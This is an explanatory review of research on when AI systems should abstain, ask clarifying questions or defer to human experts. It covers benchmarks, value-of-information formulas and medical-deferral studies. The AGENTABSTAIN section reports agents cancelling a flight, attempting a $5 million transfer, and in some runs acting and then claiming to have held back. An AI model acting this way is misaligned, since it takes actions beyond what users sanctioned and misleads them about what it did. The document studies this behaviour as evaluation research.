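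Consumer chatbots still sometimes answer when they should express doubt. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined repeated answers from several leading chatbots to 22 questions about public life. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

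### Searching for answers that do not exist

AA-Omniscience gives models no tools. With a search tool, a model can often look up a fact it lacks, but searching can also make an unanswerable question seem answerable. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without access to Wikipedia. Some questions came in similar pairs, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to and how many eggs a tiger lays.

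With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell in eight of the nine models. Hermes3-3B, a small model, dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. Search therefore typically helped much more than it hurt, at least on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Correct abstention fell most on questions that lacked necessary information, since there is nearly always some document that seems to fit one reading of them.

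Repeated searching worsens the tradeoff between accuracy and abstention. When researchers let o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but its abstention kept getting worse. Models abstained more often when the documents they found indicated that the question had no answer. Such documents are uncommon because people rarely write down facts as obvious as that tigers do not lay eggs.

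### Agents that should stop before acting

A model working as an agent, using tools to send messages, move money or change files, can do harm before it writes any answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other contains a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records, and the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification without taking the critical action.

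An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. The score therefore penalizes abstaining too much as well as too little, and an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chose at random would pass at most 25% of pairs on average. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models available by May 2026.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both correct |
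|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have nearly the same overall score but make different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often goes ahead when it should stop, and Claude Opus 4.7 more often fails to complete a task it should carry out. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should refuse than on those it should carry out. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

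Agents were no more careful when a mistake would have had lasting effects. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information.

On the tasks that called for abstention, agents stopped and said so in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8% they took no harmful action but never told the user that there was a problem, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), which were the most deceptive for the user, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the lack of money in the simulated account stopped them. On tasks where the warning sign appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of the failures were cases in which a tool returned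 the warning and the agent carried on.

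## Deciding when to ask a clarifying question

A model that lacks a detail can often get it from the user instead of giving up on the task. But a question takes the user's time, and the reply may not change what the model does. A model should therefore ask only when the expected improvement from the reply is worth the user's time.

### What a reply is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this rule as a formula. Let b stand for the model's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) for the expected score of the best response it could give now. After a reply y, the beliefs become b_y. The value of a question q is

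VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The model asks its most valuable question if that value exceeds the cost c, and otherwise responds at once.

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model is right 90% of the time if it answers the reading the user meant, and always wrong if it answers the other. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If the model guesses the more likely reading, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so its expected score is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. If the user says which reading they meant, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The user's reply therefore raises the expected score by 0.72.

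| Probability of the likelier reading | Score for a wrong answer | Guessing | After a reply | Value of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | −1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | −5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

When the likelier reading has a probability of 0.95, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.09. If errors become five times as bad, the value of the user's reply triples, even though the model's confidence in its guess stays at 85.5%. Dong and colleagues' main objection to a fixed confidence threshold is that it would treat these two cases alike.

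Asking gains nothing if the request has only one reading and the model lacks the fact, because the user's reply doesn't change the expected score. A weak model may gain nothing even when the request is ambiguous. Suppose the two readings have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model is right only 30% of the time when it answers the correct one. A reply raises its expected score for answering from −0.64 to −0.40, but abstaining scores 0, so it should abstain with or without the reply. This fits Baan and colleagues' finding that perfect clarification raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

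People follow the rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 118 participants instructions such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask which one. A second possible cabinet raised the rating by about 20 points, but a third made no difference. The risk of a more serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised it by only about 4 points. Participants seem to have responded much more to whether there was doubt than to how much there was or what was at stake.

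### Informative questions that change nothing

Many systems choose questions by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that a reply brings. If θ is what the user wants and H is entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for semantic entropy, then

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ_y p(y) · H(θ | y)

A yes-or-no question can yield at most 1 bit of information on average. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) explains that, in guessing games, a question reaches this maximum when it splits equally likely candidates in half.

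However, a reply can remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting the response. For the question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, suppose the model assigns a 90% probability that the user means the 2016 film, and a 50% probability that the user wants the answer for a quiz rather than out of curiosity. Asking about the purpose would gain 1 bit of information, while asking about the film would gain only 0.47 bits. But the purpose doesn't affect the answer, so that reply is worth nothing. With the scores used above, the reply about the film is worth 0.18.

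*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two criteria. Its system, REVOIR, asks a question when the estimated value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the estimated value of acting. A variant measures value by the reduction in uncertainty instead of the quality of the answer, and is otherwise identical. The test used ambiguous factual questions and a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. A language model graded each final answer from 0 to 1.

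With Llama-3.1-8B and the highest limit on questions, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.553, while the information-gain variant asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. On two stronger models, the variant scored slightly higher but asked more questions. The differences in score are small throughout, partly because there was little room to improve, as even an agent that paraphrased the reference answer scored only about 0.62.

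How badly information gain misleads depends on what the uncertainty is about. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures the spread of answers instead of the spread of possible intentions. It computes semantic entropy from five different language models' answers to the request, then simulates a reply to a candidate question and repeats the process. If all five answers differ at first and four agree after the reply, the entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.50 (in natural logarithms), a gain of 1.11. Asking why the user wants to know would leave the answers unchanged and gain nothing. This measure still ignores the stakes, since it counts a disagreement about a gift idea the same as one about a drug dose.

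### From an unclear request to a question

A system needs to detect that information is missing, list what the user might mean, choose a question and decide when to stop asking. Designers have built these steps in different ways.

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes a coding assistant that uses a small classifier to rate the clarity of each request on a four-point scale. If the request is unclear, a second model asks about it, and the classifier then rates the request again together with the reply. CLAIM's data pipeline flags a request if the five answers disagree at all, because its entropy threshold is 0.45 and a single dissenting answer gives 0.50. Models also disagree when they lack a fact, so another model judges whether the request itself is complete, and a further model settles any conflict between the two signals.

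REVOIR has a language model propose five things the user might mean. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the system turns the scores into probabilities. A meaning the model doesn't propose cannot influence the decision about whether to ask a clarifying question.

*Choosing the question.* REVOIR then writes five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates a reply from a user with each of the five intentions, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and estimates its quality. It subtracts a penalty that is zero while the messages stay within a word limit and rises to 1 as they reach twice that limit. Dong and colleagues simplify this step by allowing only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the model can list the possible replies.

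Both systems stop asking when no question is useful enough to justify asking it. They look only one question ahead, so they can miss a question whose reply is useless by itself but makes the next question useful.

All these estimates come from language models, and errors in them matter most when the penalty for asking a question is high. Dong and colleagues tested the rule in a guessing game where the model had to identify either an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1, or a disease from a list of 15, for a reward of 10. They compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when unsure, and asking until confidence passed a threshold. The table shows Gemini-2.5-Flash's results with the rule and with the best of the other methods, with that method's settings tuned separately for each penalty.

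| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the best alternative was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Five questions every time |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 | No questions |

The rule did well without any tuning when the penalty for asking a question was low, while the best threshold changed with the penalty. At the highest penalty, the rule did worse than never asking. With accurate estimates it would not have asked any questions there, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The researchers chose the penalties themselves. Nobody in these studies measured how much a question burdens a real user, and the rule's decisions depend heavily on that number.

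### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Most chatbots don't run such a procedure. They ask only if their training and prompt lead them to, and Su and Cardie reported in *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) that the models they tested almost never did. They gave ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In one test, they asked each model whether a question was ambiguous. In another, they asked it the question itself, and a separate model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. They ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

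| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | The same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

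The first and third columns show a gap between calling a question ambiguous and asking about it. GPT-4o called four-fifths of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked a clarifying question about only one in 200. The gap is less striking given that most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, as the second column shows. Qwen2.5-14B called clear and ambiguous questions ambiguous almost equally often, so it barely distinguished them. Averaged over the two kinds of question, no model judged more than about 62% correctly without the passages.

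Retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. They also made eight of the ten models less likely to ask for clarification on ambiguous questions, and made none more likely to. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable and don't use it to look for other readings. Passages also reduced unnecessary requests for clarification on clear questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of clear questions without passages, a higher rate than on ambiguous ones, and on 0.5% with them.

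The test used old models and sorted responses only into refusals, clarifying questions and answers. A response that named the film it assumed, or gave the answer for both films, therefore counted as an answer. Some responses that seemed to ignore the ambiguity may have handled it reasonably.

More recent models also tend not to ask clarifying questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4-mini to reason and then either ask or answer, it asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose its answer. Su and Cardie attribute the lack of questions to training that rewards responses people rate as helpful, though they did not test that explanation.

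### Prompting and training models to ask

The easiest approach is to prompt the model to ask when it needs to. Dong and colleagues found that this worked better than never asking, but the results were inconsistent and worse than those of more structured methods. With only a prompt, the model has to rely on its own confidence to decide and has no way to weigh the drawbacks of asking.

Supervised training shows a model examples of unclear requests paired with good questions. Darji and Lutellier fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, on 9,969 such pairs written by GPT-4o-mini. Undergraduate programmers compared its questions with the original model's on 100 unclear requests. They preferred the trained model's questions in 68% of cases for precision and focus, but in only 45% for fit with the programming task, with many ties. Because every request was unclear, the comparison measured the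 quality of the questions but not whether the model asks them only when a request is unclear.

Yang and colleagues tested both abilities. They used their five-model pipeline to build about 10,000 training examples without human labels, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table covers two of their three benchmarks. ClariLM-test consists of synthetic requests, and CLAMBER covers ambiguous requests on general topics. "Right detail" means that another language model judged the question to be about the missing information.

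| Model | Right decision to ask or answer, ClariLM-test | The same, CLAMBER | Right detail, ClariLM-test | The same, CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 55.7% | 53.1% | 21.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 76.9% | 57.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned, questions not chosen by information gain | 77.7% | 60.4% | 43.1% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned, questions chosen by information gain | 79.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
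| The same with reinforcement learning (CLAIM) | 81.9% | 65.2% | 56.8% | 63.7% |
| ClariLM, an earlier trained model | 81.3% | 64.2% | 52.5% | 62.9% |

Choosing the training questions by information gain had little effect on when the model asked but a large effect on what it asked about. Reinforcement learning improved both by a few points, but on the third benchmark, IN3, which consists of vague task instructions, the share of questions about the right detail fell from 71.6% to 63.2%. CLAIM roughly matched ClariLM with about a twelfth of the training examples, but its decisions on CLAMBER were right only 65% of the time, where chance is 50%.

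Reinforcement learning can also reward a question for its effect on the task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch another agent at work and step in with a question when needed. The agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers in a benchmark called τ-Bench. The reward for a question Q with reply A, in context x, was the resulting rise in the log-probability that the model gave to the customer's true goal G, divided by the number of tokens L in the goal:

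R = (1/L) · [ln P(G | x, Q, A) − ln P(G | x)]

Staying silent earns zero reward, and an exchange that makes the true goal seem less likely earns a negative reward. Because G is the goal the task requires, this kind of information gain is less likely to reward irrelevant questions.

Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. Qwen3-8B, a larger model without this training, asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%. Rewarding questions that a language model judged to be well written led to 8.0% success on airline tasks with one agent, compared with 17.3% for the information-gain reward. These differences are less certain than they look because there were only 50 airline tasks, so each one counts for two percentage points.

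That agent succeeded on an average of 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with them. When the researchers told it everything the customer wanted from the start, it still succeeded on only 18%, so nearly all its failures had causes that questions could not fix. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger agent, improved from 33.3% to 39.7% with questions. As in the worked example, a reply helps more when the model can use it.

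Training can improve a model's questions without teaching it when to stop asking. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed photo captions, removed up to 15 details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. Qwen3-8B asked a simulated user one question for each missing detail, and its reward was the share of those details in its final description. Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without asking any questions, the trained model recovered about 14% of the details and the untrained model about 15%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

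When the researchers let the trained models decide how many questions to ask, the models stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less. The researchers had fixed the number of questions during training, so the models had never learned from the reward when to stop.

Training is not always necessary. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences using only examples in the prompt. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. However, REVOIR needs more computation because it simulates many conversations before each real question, while a trained model produces its question in one pass.

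### Stating an assumption or answering every reading

A model that is unsure what the user means can also guess, state its assumption and let the user correct it. This takes no extra effort from the user when the guess is right. In the example with readings at 0.6 and 0.4, suppose that answering a question and making a correction each subtract 0.1 from the value of the answer. Asking gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. Stating an assumption gives 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76, because only four users in ten have to correct it.

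This comparison assumes that users notice when the model has misunderstood them and that the first answer does no harm. If half of the misunderstood users overlook the mistake, the expected score falls to 0.42, well below the score for asking. The model therefore has to make its assumption easy to see. Any action it takes based on that assumption also has to be reversible, which a money transfer or a cancelled flight may not be.

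Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a model should usually attempt the task unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear to act on. The version quoted in *SpecEval* (2025) adds that a trivial question may waste the user's time, and that stating an assumption may work better.

REVOIR arrives at similar behaviour by calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reran their factual questions with a simulated user who could correct a wrong answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed two to four questions and corrections in total, compared with up to 5.6 questions without corrections, and its answers were about as good. The other methods they tested asked more questions when the user could correct mistakes.

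When a short factual question is ambiguous, it is often simplest to answer every interpretation. If a user asks who voiced Kaa in The Jungle Book, they can read "Sterling Holloway in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016" faster than they could answer a clarifying question. Kirichenko and colleagues count this kind of response as correct in their abstention benchmark. It becomes clumsy when there are many interpretations, and the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample had 4.3 on average.

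People switch strategy at about this point. In another experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues had 125 participants choose a bartender's reply to a customer who asks what drinks there are. When the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink and the bar had two of each, participants tended to list everything. When the bar had four of each, they more often asked what the customer wanted. If the customer almost certainly wanted one kind, participants more often listed only that kind from the longer menu.

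Misreading a request wastes more work when the task is long. For research agents that write whole reports, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates responses that ask a clarifying question, responses that state an assumption and proceed, and responses that show no awareness that the request is unclear. Only the last kind gives the reader no sign that the report may answer a different question from the one they had in mind.

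### Needless questions

A model that asks more readily will also ask about requests that were already clear. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested language agents that turn an engineer's written brief into settings for a structural design program. Letting the main agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about tasks whose briefs were complete. The paper warns that engineers could trade the work of setting up the program for repeatedly confirming what they had already written.

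The agents' notes were a poor guide to when a question was needed. The agents noted an assumption in five of the six wrong set-ups, but also in 19 of the 41 right ones. A system that asked whenever they noted an assumption would have asked 24 questions to catch five errors.

As with abstention, the share of clarifying questions that are needless depends on how many requests are clear. Suppose a chatbot asked for clarification whenever it judged a user's question ambiguous, and had the same error rates as GPT-4.1 in Su and Cardie's test. On their sample, where 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous, about a third of its clarifying questions would be needless. If only 10% of users' questions were ambiguous, 86% would be needless. Making models ask whenever they report ambiguity would therefore be a mistake for most services, at least until the models report it more accurately.

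Needless questions can also worsen the model's work. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions per task and found that the success rate rose from about 15% with no questions allowed to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They think long exchanges add material that distracts the agent.

### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all these results come from conversations in which a language model plays the user. This lets researchers run thousands of conversations, but simulated users are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents succeeded on 63.6% of customer-service tasks with human users and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information early, went along with the agent's errors and never became truly frustrated.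 In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' turns contained a polite phrase such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of people's turns.

Simulated users give fuller replies than people do, which exaggerates the gain from asking. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that they are also less likely to leave. Testing with them therefore understates the risk of asking. In the example with readings at 0.95 and 0.05, guessing is worth 0.71 and a reply brings the score to 0.8. If an abandoned conversation scores 0, asking is worse than guessing once more than about 11% of users leave, even with no penalty for asking the users who stay.

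A simulated user that reveals the whole goal in reply to any question can also spoil training, because the model then earns a high reward even for vague questions. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a simulated user that gave out information only when the question was specific and relevant. Pranav M R and colleagues tried making the simulated user impatient, so that it stopped replying at an unpredictable point. This brought no clear benefit, even in tests with equally impatient simulated users.

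They also tested their model with people, which few of these studies did. In a preregistered experiment, 76 participants each tried to reproduce six photographs. For each photograph, they wrote a request, answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15, and then received an image. Half of the rounds used the trained model and half used the original.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
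|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model produced better matches with fewer questions and in less time, though its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers. The similarity score runs up to 1, so the gains are small. Across four ways of comparing texts and images, the trained model's advantage over the original was 0.014 to 0.034 with people and 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users. The two settings also differed in that the human participants wrote their own requests, often in detail, and could look at the photograph throughout. The experiment shows that simulated practice can teach a model to ask better questions, but it does not test whether the model can decide when to ask them, because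 participants chose when the questions ended.

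## Handing uncertain cases to a person

When the user can't supply the missing information, the system can defer to someone with more expertise, such as a radiologist or a fraud analyst. That person can also be wrong, and their time is limited, so a model's low confidence alone is not enough reason to hand over a case.

### The deferral rule

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty. For deferral, the penalty is the chance that the person gets this particular case wrong, plus the cost of their time. If an error costs 1 and the person's time costs t, the system should defer case x when

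P(person wrong | x) + t < P(model wrong | x)

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives a deferral rule that doesn't account for time. The system defers to a person whenever that person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred X-ray, and the radiologist on duty has a 55% chance. A fixed threshold of 75% would send the X-ray to the radiologist, but the deferral rule leaves it with the model. The rule can also hand over a case the model would probably get right. If the model is 90% likely to be right and a specialist 99%, deferring is worthwhile as long as taking up the specialist's time is less than 9% as bad as a wrong answer.

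The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a missed pneumonia and 1 for a false alarm, the model's best answer for a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia is "pneumonia", which has an expected penalty of 0.7. A clinician who misses 10% of pneumonias and raises a false alarm for 20% of other patients has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.29. The system should therefore defer if the penalty for using the clinician's time is less than 0.41. For a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia, the expected penalty is 0.25 for the model and 0.215 for the clinician, so the system should defer only if the penalty for the clinician's time is less than 0.035.

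Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, including about 770 of the 800 it is most certain of but only 130 of the other 200. Clinicians working alone get 150 of those 200 right. If the AI defers all 200 to them, the combination gets 770 + 150 = 920 right, or 92.0%.

Deferring fewer cases might do even better. Suppose the 200 uncertain cases divide like this:

| AI's certainty | Cases | AI right | Clinicians right |
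|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| Very low | 100 | 55 | 80 |

Deferring only the second group gives 770 + 75 + 80 = 925 right answers and takes half as much of the clinicians' time. The AI is unsure about the first group too, but clinicians do worse on it.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, found that results got worse when an AI referred too many cases to doctors. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with assessments by 66 doctors, and calculated the combined accuracy of the AI and doctors as the AI referred more cases. The best share of cases for the AI to keep was 60% with one method of estimating confidence and 95% with another. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the best combination had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed tumours against false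 alarms) about 4% higher than either the AI or the doctors alone, and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best confidence measure for each model after seeing the results.

### Learning when to defer

The simplest method is to defer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. For a model that scores disease from 0 to 1, this means deferring on middle scores, such as 0.3 to 0.7. The designer sets this range using past cases where both the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are known. The model doesn't have to change.

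Another approach trains the model and the deferral rule together. As Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) recount in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Madras and colleagues proposed this in 2018 because thresholds on confidence ignore how well the person performs. They called it learning to defer. Let h(x) be the model's answer, m the person's answer and y the truth, and let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The system's error on a case is

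(1 − r(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · 1[m ≠ y]

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Neural networks learn through small adjustments, and this quantity changes only in jumps, so they need a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treat "defer" as one more label. For each case the network assigns probabilities s to all the diagnoses and to deferring, and training minimises

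Loss = −ln s_y − 1[m = y] · ln s_defer

The first term raises the probability the network assigns to the true diagnosis. The second raises the probability it assigns to deferring, but only in cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each diagnosis becomes proportional to its chance of being true, and the output for deferring becomes proportional to the person's chance of being right. If two diagnoses have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 and the person is right 70% of the time, dividing each number by their sum of 1.7 gives outputs of 0.35, 0.24 and 0.41. Deferring has the highest output, so the case goes to the person, as the deferral rule requires.

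Joint training lets the model specialise in the cases it will keep. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) analysed how much performance a system can lose if its developers train the model and the deferral rule one after the other, and also found a loss in an experiment on small photographs. But Alves and colleagues object that a jointly trained model will perform worst on the cases it is trained to defer, which it may have to decide when staff are away. Joint training also requires changing the model, and hospitals often buy diagnostic AI that regulators don't allow them to alter, so a separate deferral rule is more practical for them.

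All these methods choose between the person's answer and the model's, which can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the person and the model are each right half the time, so every deferral rule is also right half the time, although a predictor with both sets of information would do better. Suppose a patient has a disease when exactly one of two signs is present, and the clinician sees one sign while the model sees the other. Each can only guess, but a predictor that used both signs would always be right.

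One remedy is to send some of the model's information with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a language-model system that reads medical reports, defers the cases whose estimated probability of disease is closest to 50%, and gives the clinician the main reason for and against the diagnosis. This can help, but exposes the clinician to the reasoning of a model that is probably unreliable on that case.

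### Several experts and limited time

With several experts, the system compares its own expected error with each expert's, and whichever has the lowest handles the case. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends Mozannar and Sontag's training loss to this setting. It needs every expert's opinion on every training case, which few organisations have. It also doesn't limit workload, so if one expert is better than everyone else, that expert gets every case.

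If a clinician has time for only one more case, the system should defer the one where the clinician would most improve the chance of a correct answer, which is not always the one where the model is least certain. Deferring a case where the model is 70% likely to be right and the clinician 95% raises that chance by 25 percentage points. If the model is 55% likely to be right and the clinician 60%, deferring raises it by only five.

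The system also has to consider all the assignments together. Suppose two analysts can each take one case, with these chances of being right:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B | 90% | 60% |

If case 1 goes to the analyst who is best at it, case 2 goes to analyst B, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the assignments raises it to 1.80.

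Alves and colleagues propose a system that makes this calculation for a whole batch of cases. One model estimates the chance of fraud, another estimates each analyst's chance of being right, and a solver assigns the cases to minimize the expected penalty within everyone's limits. The system needs only one analyst's opinion per training case, and the limits can change from day to day without retraining. In fraud-detection tests with different penalties for missed fraud and false alarms, it reduced the total penalty by an average of 8.4%, though the nine analysts in each team were simulated.

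Estimates of a person's accuracy can go out of date within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the rate of correctly clearing healthy women fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their method gives the deferral rule a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right, so it can send fewer cases to someone who is tiring. This improved accuracy on three tasks, again with simulated experts. In a real clinic the record would have gaps, because the system can check the person's accuracy only on cases it defers, and a biopsy result may take weeks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how to learn from such late and selective feedback when experts are also overloaded.

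### Selective deferral in medical imaging

Google researchers built a deferral system, CoDoC, that works with a finished diagnostic AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested it on screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis.

CoDoC needs three inputs for each training case: the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It never uses the image. It uses these inputs to estimate how accurate the AI and the clinician are at each score, and it defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that these are typically the middle scores. An adjustable weight sets how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm.

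CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many different intervals can fit a small set of past cases equally well, with no good way to choose among them. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with a direct search for the best cut-offs. The two gave almost identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on small ones.

The table gives some of the results as percentages, with sensitivity before specificity in each cell. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears.

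| Test cases | Deferred cases go to | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms | One reader | 72.6 / 91.8 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| UK mammograms | Two readers, with a third if needed | 68.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| US mammograms, a different AI | One reader | 96.7 / 90.9 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 |
| US mammograms, a new population | One reader | 56.9 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 |
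| Tuberculosis X-rays, AI product 3 | One reader | 89.2 / 67.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, AI product 5 | One reader | 91.8 / 71.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 |

The second row is the most impressive because it compares CoDoC with the UK standard of care, two readers with arbitration. The test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. CoDoC found about as many cancers as the standard process but needed 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1. It would also have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of only about a fifth.

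Some of the other gains are less clear. In the first row, CoDoC's sensitivity was 7.7 points higher than the AI's, but its specificity was 2.1 points lower. The researchers counted that specificity as no worse because the drop was within a five-point margin. Only 16 women in 1,000 had cancer, so CoDoC found about one more cancer per 1,000 women and raised about 21 more false alarms. The test set in the third row contained only about 30 cancers, and the AI's lower sensitivity there reflects a difference of three cancers.

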